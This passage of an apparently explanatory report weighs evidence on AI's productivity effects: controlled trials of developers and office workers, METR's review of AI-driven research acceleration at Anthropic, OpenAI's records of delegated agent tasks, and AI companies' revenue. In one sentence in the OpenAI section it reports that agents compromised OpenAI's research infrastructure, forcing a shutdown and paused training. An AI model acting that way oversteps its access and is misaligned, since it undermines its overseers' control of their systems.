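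The estimate applies to the tools of the time, used by people with their existing habits, in a firm that has not reorganised. The researchers set adoption themselves, so it is no longer an unknown in the five-term formula, but the estimate still combines transfer, the share of work covered and the return. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, separates laboratory trials, which isolate causes better, from field trials in real workplaces, which reveal more about ordinary work. Laboratory trials usually measure what AI adds once somebody has picked a suitable task for it, whereas workers in field trials have to find those tasks themselves.

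### METR's two trials of software developers

The best-known trial found that AI made people slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers for METR in early 2025. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured

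S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and found that S was 19%, after adjusting for how hard the tasks were. A two-hour task took about 2 hours 23 minutes. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Developers could ignore AI even on tasks randomly assigned to allow it, so access could have slowed them down only if they misjudged when it would help or accepted a slower pace because the work felt easier. Becker and colleagues list five likely causes of the slowdown: over-optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and the model's lack of information that the developers knew but had never written down. The developers accepted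 fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote.

Becker and colleagues treat the result as some evidence that benchmarks overstate ability. In early tests, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix for these projects, but it left out documentation or tests, or broke style rules, much like the fixes that maintainers rejected in METR's later study. Developers' familiarity with the code is a separate cause, because someone who already knows which line to change has little to gain even from a good assistant. Developers also showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, though that is only about a week of full-time work.

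METR started a second trial in August 2025, when developers were turning to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
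| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest time savings, but both intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the pay cut probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

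If developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most, a trial will understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and half the time on the other four. All ten would take 20 hours without AI and 15.4 hours with it, a saving of 23%. If the developer withholds the four tasks on which AI saves half the time, the comparison is between 12 hours and 11.4, and the measured saving falls to 5%. If the developer withholds only two of those four, the measured saving is 16%. This error occurs even when tasks are properly assigned at random, and recruiting more developers who behaved the same way would not correct it.

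*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to estimate how much missing tasks and developers might have distorted the result. The average time saving was 6%, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. Assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that their savings were near the top of the observed range, TFD estimated an average saving of about 20%. This estimate is rough and its assumptions are deliberately generous, but a missing task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2 would be far outside the observed range.

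The size of the bias depends on whether developers can tell in advance which tasks AI will speed up. In early 2025 they could not tell whether AI was helping them on average. TFD's comparison suggests that by late 2025 their forecasts had some value, although TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

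METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials with set tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI. This would stop developers from holding back individual tasks they don't want to do without AI, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

### Larger trials in other workplaces

Some of the largest trials have been in customer support. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 5,940 support staff at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, some of whom had an AI assistant for four weeks. At the start of each chat, the assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which staff could edit or ignore. Staff with the assistant finished chats faster and got better ratings from customers. But the solutions were no more likely to last, since customers came back with the same problem within three days about as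 often as before.

In a 17-day trial with 647 workers in August 2024, Alibaba also tested an AI agent that handled whole chats under human supervision. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, found that chats became shorter on average, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kinds of chat the agent could take on. Supervisors could often rescue a chat when the agent met a technical problem, but were less successful once the customer was annoyed. Fewer than 10% of chats were standard enough for the agent to attempt, so even a perfect agent would have left the rest to people.

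Writing trials have found larger gains. *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023), a trial with 453 professionals, found that ChatGPT cut time on writing tasks by 40% and raised quality by 18%. Results were less consistent in a newer trial, *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026), in which 128 employees at an industrial company had to find information, present it and create something new. AI made them faster at all three tasks but lowered the quality of their work on the first, a loss that measuring only time would have missed.

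Office software offers a broader test because people in many kinds of job use it. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. Half of them received Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into programs for email, documents and meetings. Access to Copilot cut time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, about 3% of a 40-hour week. For workers who became regular users because they had access, the estimated saving was 3.6 hours a week.

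Both numbers come from the same data. If only regular users save time, the average saving (1.3) equals the saving per regular user (3.6) multiplied by the share of workers who become regular users because of the trial. That share is therefore about 36%. Occasional users probably saved some time too, in which case the figure for regular users is too high.

Copilot did not change how long people spent in meetings, even though that was where they used it most. Workers can answer email faster on their own, but they need other people's agreement to shorten a meeting. This fits the slow adoption explanation. So does the variation between firms, since workers with access used Copilot in an average of 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. But workers whose close colleagues also had Copilot changed their habits in much the same way as everyone else. Dillon and colleagues conclude that bigger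 changes need time and effort from the whole organisation. It is also possible that summarising meetings doesn't save much time.

Results from other coding trials mostly differ from METR's first result. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that AI assistants increased the number of completed tasks by 26% in three field experiments with 4,867 developers. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) report that some field trials found no significant change in merged pull requests, while others found a clear increase. They also studied Microsoft's introduction of coding agents in early 2026 and found that engineers who adopted them merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. However, Microsoft did not assign the tools at random, and engineers who were already merging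 more code were more likely to try them.

The studies disagree partly because researchers count different things. Developers can merge more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by defining each task before randomly assigning it to be done with or without AI. More code also doesn't necessarily lead to more products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code without a matching increase in new software releases. Weak links such as testing, approval or deciding what to build would produce this result if they still took people as long as before.

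### Who gains

In many of these trials, the weakest workers gained the most. Suppose an AI assistant's drafts would score 70 out of 100. A worker who would have scored 50 alone can use the draft and gain 20 points, while one who would have scored 90 gains nothing and loses the time spent reading it. Trials of the same model can therefore show large gains among beginners and none among experts.

At Alibaba, the top fifth of support staff did worse with the assistant, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. These workers used the assistant less than their colleagues, so overreliance is an unlikely cause. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once, since those who used it spent longer away from each chat.

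AI can also help people with work they have never learned to do. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tested 673 final-year German IT apprentices and found that AI raised their performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training. Apprentices who knew more about AI generally gained more. In a similar trial, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues) gave 573 consultants data science problems that ChatGPT could not solve alone. Consultants with ChatGPT did better than those without it, but not as well as expert data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they did no better than the consultants who had never had it.

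In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product ideas, and individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. If a firm can get equally good ideas from one person instead of two, it can save a good deal of labour, but only if it changes how it staffs its projects.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* randomised access to a GPT-4-based assistant that gave general business advice to small firms in Kenya, and found no statistically significant average effect on revenue or profit. Running a shop involves many loosely defined problems, and good advice doesn't help an owner who lacks the money or customers to act on it.

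### Reported savings and measured savings

People usually report larger gains than trials measure. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Someone who does 40 hours of work in 33 gets about 21% more done per hour. Scientists put most of the saved time back into research, but they also spent a lot of time checking AI output. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. AI had produced ideas faster than laboratories could test them, so the hours saved may add less to completed research than they seem to. Google, which sells AI to researchers, co-led the study.

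Time savings are also very unequal. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 20,275 US workers in summer 2026. A third said they used AI at least monthly and saved an hour or more a week, but the 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of the total time saved. A trial that recruits ordinary employees will include few such people, so its average time saving could be modest even if their reports are accurate.

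AI can also increase workers' speed much more than the value of their work. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the change in their work's value were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in one day instead of three, but this adds little value if they would never have bothered to build it by hand.

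Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to.

Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time, but METR's late-2025 trial measured reductions of 4% and 18%. The true figure for those developers could be anywhere between the trial and survey results, because the trial was missing many of the tasks where AI helped most and the survey included tasks that people would not have done without AI. METR knows of only one study that compared measured and reported savings for the same people. In that study, its own early-2025 trial, the two differed by about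 40 percentage points. One study is too little evidence to correct other surveys. Most of the trials also tested models from 2024 or earlier, while the surveys covered newer ones, so better AI may account for some of the difference.

### Why a short trial can't measure a lag

The trials rule out the most extreme form of benchmark overstatement, in which models perform well only on tests, because workers with AI were often faster, and sometimes better, at real work. But most of the measured gains are far smaller than benchmark scores would suggest if a model's successes needed no checking. Experts, who do much of the work that benchmarks are supposed to represent, also gained less than beginners. Both findings are consistent with benchmark ability carrying over only partly to real work, but also with models working well on a small share of each person's job.

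Trials are less informative about slow adoption. Suppose AI lets insurance staff prepare 25% more claims, but the one manager who must approve every claim is already fully occupied. A three-month trial would find no increase in completed claims, while a trial that counted prepared claims would find a 25% increase. If the firm later let staff approve small claims themselves, output could rise by up to 25%, but neither trial would show whether the firm would ever change its approval process.

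The design of most trials also prevents reorganisation. A manager can't replace a weekly meeting with AI summaries if half the team has no access to them. Running a trial for longer helps only partly, because developers replace their models every few months, workers without access find other AI tools, and, as METR discovered, people refuse to work without AI. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a registered trial of sales and support staff at a large technology firm, ran for several quarters in 2024 and 2025, long enough to show whether individuals get more out of AI with practice. But it assigned access to employees within one company, so it can't show what would happen if the whole company changed.

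*Mapping AI into Production* reports a trial of 515 fast-growing start-ups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Compared with the rest, these firms found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Both groups had access to the same models, so the result is good evidence that at least some firms were getting much less from AI than they could.

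The largest revenue gains went to the top tenth of firms, and start-up revenues vary so much that a few successes can greatly change the average. The trial suggests that finding uses for AI is a bottleneck, but start-ups have few established procedures to undo. A bank that already knows where AI would help may still need years to change its systems and staffing.

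## How much AI speeds up the companies that build it

AI companies face far fewer obstacles to adopting AI than a bank does. Their staff are expert users who get new models before customers do, few laws restrict how they write research code, and they have strong commercial reasons to reorganise around anything that helps them build the next model sooner. If AI added little to their work, slow adoption would be a poor explanation for its small effect elsewhere, whereas a large gain would mean that benchmarks must measure some real ability, at least in AI research.

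### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI usage. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The data covered unreleased Anthropic models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to try them, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

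Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

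That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index has no natural unit, so the result also depends on how METR assumes difficulty varies among tasks. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

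Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's data on unreleased models make a lasting change in the rate of progress more likely. Data on released models alone could have shown a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so they were probably not looking for evidence to confirm it.

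Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence, so anyone who accepts the doubling as more than a benchmark trend is relying on METR's judgment. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

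Anthropic may have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up its research. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like AI that builds better AI. But its safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold, which gives it a reason to report less. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

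### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR had to separate AI's contribution from other causes without a comparison group. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Hiring was harder to rule out, and one researcher called it probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help.

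METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. On that estimate, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast if the overall pace has doubled, or 1.24 times as fast if the overall pace is only 1.3 times what it was. The 80% is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the attribution. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

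Cotra also argues that AI must speed up researchers by much more than it speeds up progress. Suppose better algorithms and more training compute have contributed equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for progress to go twice as fast, because ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. If algorithms had contributed two thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

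Finding better algorithms takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important, which gives

R = √(L × K)

where R is the rate of algorithmic progress, L is labour and K is the compute available for experiments. If K doesn't change, labour has to rise ninefold for R to triple. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and arrives at a labour speed-up of four to nine times. The figure rises to about ten after several months of faster progress, because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner.

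Anthropic's staff report something similar. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. This is weak confirmation, because staff voted with emoji and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up, as METR's first trial of developers found. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing.

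The amount of code produced suggests a smaller speed-up, though these figures come from earlier in the year. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person each day as they had before 2025. The company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, researchers must be getting more than twice as much done, though some colleagues disagree.

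A twofold labour speed-up would not be enough to explain METR's result. In Cotra's model, it would make algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast and total progress only 20% to 30% faster. If the true speed-up is closer to twofold than tenfold, either labour matters more than the model assumes or something other than AI caused most of the acceleration.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats a fourfold speed-up from AI as equal to the gain Anthropic would get if every technical employee could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into each hour. In April 2026 Redwood considered a speed-up that large very unlikely. A researcher who writes code eight times as fast can easily be less than four times as productive overall, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare may still wait days for a training run.

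If Cotra's model is roughly right, even a company with very little friction turns a tenfold gain for its researchers into only a twofold gain in progress, because progress also depends on computing power, which grows no faster than before. But the gain could still grow, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

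### OpenAI's records of delegated tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), released on November 18, estimates how often coding agents finish individual tasks that the company's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
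|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's basic curve to the middle of each range gives a 50% time horizon of a little under one hour in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, but the October horizon is only about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours.

Some of that difference comes from what each organisation counts. METR's tasks are self-contained, while OpenAI's researchers give agents ordinary work, which may depend on things nobody has written down. A task also no longer counts as unaided once a researcher steps in, whether because the agent is stuck or because the researcher has changed the plan. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, according to OpenAI's *Research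 acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier post from September. Agents can therefore be useful on many tasks they don't finish alone.

The rise since March is an unreliable measure of how much the models improved, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose agents can complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones. If routine tasks went from 26% to 72% of the work that researchers delegated, the success rate would double from 23% to 46% without any change in the models. The increase would come from people learning to use AI, which is part of diffusion lag. The rise could also understate the improvement. OpenAI found that researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, so the success rate on a fixed set of tasks might have risen even more.

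The grading adds another uncertainty. For the September post, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge overrated newer models, and a similar error by OpenAI's agent would exaggerate progress. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

Researchers' use of agents suggests that they find them valuable. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices in October, up from more than $600 in mid-August. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, though, so the figure is better evidence of heavy use than of value. In answer to a survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power to keep the best coding agents. If a team's work is proportional to its size, six people with agents would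 do as much as ten without them, a gain of about 67% per person. Nobody has tried this trade, but the implied gain is far below the twelvefold speed-up in Anthropic's polls. In Cotra's model, a 67% gain would make total progress only 15% to 20% faster.

These measures also leave out time lost to problems that agents cause, which a full account of AI's usefulness would subtract. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

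### Whether the results apply to other work

An AI company's progress is partly progress on benchmarks, so the evidence is somewhat circular. If models are best at tasks that software can grade, they will help most in building models that are better at those tasks. METR's doubling could then be correct for well-specified work while messier work improved more slowly, a possibility METR raises. OpenAI measures research output by lines of code, number of experiments and its own version of Epoch's index, and these measures have a similar weakness. Researchers ran more experiments in 2026, but they also had much more computing power.

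Some evidence suggests that the improvement extends further. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which includes freelance design work very different from AI research, rose steeply in roughly the period when METR thinks Anthropic's progress doubled. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic also reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Those tasks are less tidy than most benchmarks, but success on them is evidence of improvement only in coding.

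People still do the parts of research that are hardest to specify. OpenAI's staff set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a very small fraction of what its agents write. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

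Better records could show how much of the work AI has taken over from people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, and how they split spending between people and computing power. It also suggests trials that compare teams with and without AI. Such a trial at Anthropic could have replaced METR's guess of 80% with a measurement, although the company would have had to accept slower work from the researchers without AI.

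OpenAI's records, like the controlled trials, make it hard to defend the claim that benchmarks vastly overstate AI's ability. But success varies widely even within one company. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to watch training runs for problems, but on 25% of requests to write the code that runs models for users. Both are technical jobs, and the staff who delegate them can improve their own tools when an agent fails. Accountants and nurses usually can't, so an average for AI research is a poor guide to how much the same models would help them.

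## What revenue, token volume and spending show

Outside customers pay for AI agents, whereas OpenAI's researchers don't pay list prices for theirs. If a firm pays by usage, sees the bill every month and can leave at any time, it presumably stays because it expects the AI to be worth the price. Economists call this revealed preference, meaning that what people choose to buy is evidence of what they value. If benchmarks hugely overstated what models can do, many customers should have noticed by now and stopped paying.

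Instead they are spending far more. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed to 47%, from 144% the quarter before. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal story with anonymous sources.

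OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are hard to compare. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that OpenAI adds its income from current subscriptions to a projection of customers' usage over a year. A busy month can therefore raise the projection for the whole year. Anthropic's $17.0 billion is revenue it has already earned, and multiplying it by four gives $68 billion a year.

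They also count sales through partners differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $20. Gross accounting records $100 of revenue for the AI company, while net accounting records $80. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual revenue was nearing $70 billion. Mills's follow-up in October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), corrected this to $50 billion because the earlier figure had been adjusted upward to count partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) points out that this practice makes Anthropic look larger than companies that report net revenue. If net accounting reduced Anthropic's $68 billion by the same $20 billion, its revenue would be about $48 billion, but the two companies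 may rely on partners to very different degrees.

### Who is paying, and for what

Anthropic's growth can't come only from customers trying out AI. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its net revenue retention at about 900%. On the usual definition, this means that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold, so nearly three quarters of it probably came from customers Anthropic already had a year earlier. A firm that was only trying out AI would be unlikely to increase its spending that much.

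However, retention is an average weighted by spending. If ten customers each spent $1 last year, and nine then left while the tenth now spends $90, retention is also 900%. Anthropic's sales are less concentrated than that. Its five largest customers accounted for roughly a quarter of revenue from January to September. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and about 250 of those spent over $10 million. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's profile of the company, attributes 74% of the year's revenue to the 11,900, or about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers spent about $230 each.

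Some companies buy AI to resell it as part of their own products. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, pays AI companies for the models behind its product. Its payments show that it expects lawyers to buy the product, but not how much time the lawyers save. According to Sacra, Spellbook also moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. A customer can therefore leave for reasons unrelated to the model's quality.

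Programming probably accounts for a large share of spending, but the available figures are old or poorly sourced. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest cause of Anthropic's revenue growth. In February 2026, Claude Code's revenue run rate was just over $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's $14 billion. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* puts the share at 50% to 60% by spring, but doesn't identify the reports behind that range. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, credits Claude Code with 54% of the enterprise coding market, but that is not its share of Anthropic's revenue. Even an accurate revenue figure for Claude Code would not equal spending on programming, since some people use it to write documents and many programmers use Claude through other companies' tools.

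Heavy spending on programming would fit both explanations, since models are strongest there and programmers face few obstacles to adopting them.

### What payment can miss

Customers can misjudge whether AI is helping them. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and they would presumably have kept paying for it. A company that buys AI for thousands of programmers may make the same mistake if it relies on their opinions. Repeated payment is stronger evidence that AI helps when the buyer can count results, such as resolved customer complaints, than when it relies on how productive staff feel.

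Low prices can also attract customers who would not pay the full cost. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than its revenue. But they included research and $2 billion of charges for a donation programme, so its prices probably cover the cost of serving customers. Landymore reports that OpenAI's operating loss last quarter was $13.5 billion, more than three months' revenue at its current run rate. Much of that may be spending on future models, but the loss is large enough that OpenAI could be subsidising its prices more than Anthropic.

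Not all AI revenue comes from useful work. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms, according to Sacra.

Token volume, the amount of text that models read and write, measures activity more than value. Suppose a model answers a question in 2,000 tokens, and its successor reasons for 18,000 tokens before giving the same 2,000-token answer. Token volume rises tenfold, and at Claude Opus 5.5's list price of $20 per million output tokens, the cost rises from 4 cents to 40, but the user is no better off. If a later model needed only 1,000 tokens, volume would fall sharply without any loss to the user.

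The public figures on token volume also cover only part of the market. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many companies' models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna third by tokens in the week to August 18, 2026. Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, although Anthropic was in the middle of its $17 billion quarter. OpenRouter cautions that tokens don't translate directly into requests, users or spending.

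Work of very different value can use the same number of tokens. In September, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had used 210 million tokens to search biological databases and had helped to identify an enzyme system whose function remains unknown. Even if every token were billed at Claude Fable 5.1's output price of $50 per million, the search would have cost a customer only $10,500. The enzymes could be worth far more than that, or nothing.

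### Investment and customers' commitments

Investment is larger than revenue, but it reflects what investors expect. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model that implies about $765 billion of AI capital spending in 2026, more than six times the combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Investors could be years too early even if they are right about AI. Wang and Chen compare AI to the internet in the late 1990s, when many companies' share prices rose far above what their later profits could justify, even though the technology went on to transform the economy.

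Even if they are right, their spending may not show which explanation is correct. Someone would build data centres to meet future demand if they thought today's models were excellent and firms were slow to adopt them, or if they thought today's models were poor but expected the next ones to be much better.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with payments running as late as 2045. By comparison, its customers' contracts guaranteed $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that 80% of its sales in the first half of the year came from customers who paid by usage, and that much of its revenue has no long-term commitment behind it. The lack of commitments is risky for Anthropic, but it makes the revenue better evidence of current value, because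 few customers are paying only to honour an old contract.

### Comparing revenue with pay

Discussing slow adoption in December 2025, Patel argued that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI models if the models were as capable as people, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. He said AI companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or about 10,000 times too low.

That was an exaggeration even then. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, a ten-thousandth of their pay is $3 billion, and Anthropic alone took in $4.6 billion in 2025. Its run rate was $9 billion by the end of that year. Anthropic's $68 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion now add up to about $118 billion a year, ignoring differences in their accounting. Knowledge workers' total pay is still about 250 times that amount.

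Revenue can also understate the value of the work. A buyer who pays $20 for something worth $100 adds only $20 to the AI company's sales. The table converts $118 billion of revenue into labour value under two assumptions, and counts all of it as spending on work, although some comes from leisure use.

| | If $1 of AI does $1 of work | If $1 of AI does $5 of work |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the work | $118 billion | $590 billion |
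| Share of $30 trillion in pay | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Value left to buyers after paying for AI | Nothing | $472 billion |

In the first case, buyers only break even, and checking the work would leave them worse off. In the second, competition has pushed the price of AI down to a fifth of what its work is worth. The same revenue is consistent with both cases. Total pay is also uncertain. The first percentage would be 0.6% if total pay were $20 trillion and 0.2% if it were $50 trillion.

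If AI were doing as much work as all knowledge workers, each dollar spent on it would have to replace more than $250 of labour. That is implausible as an average, so Patel is right that models have not replaced knowledge workers on a large scale. But slow adoption could also be the cause if models can do only some of the tasks in each job, and the same objection applies to his comparison to immigrants.

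Prices support his view a little further. Anthropic is short of computing power, and spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term capacity that costs much more than its long-term contracts. If its agents could replace any office worker, firms should have competed for the limited supply and pushed the price towards a worker's wage. Instead, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This suggests the customers it was trying to win would not pay close to a salary for an agent. However, newer models may be cheaper to run, rivals were cutting prices, and firms that had not yet reorganised to use agents would also have offered little.

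Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. Two of them have already passed $100 billion in combined revenue. The models may be becoming useful faster than he thought, but he could still be right about what they lack.

### Whether demand jumps when new models come out

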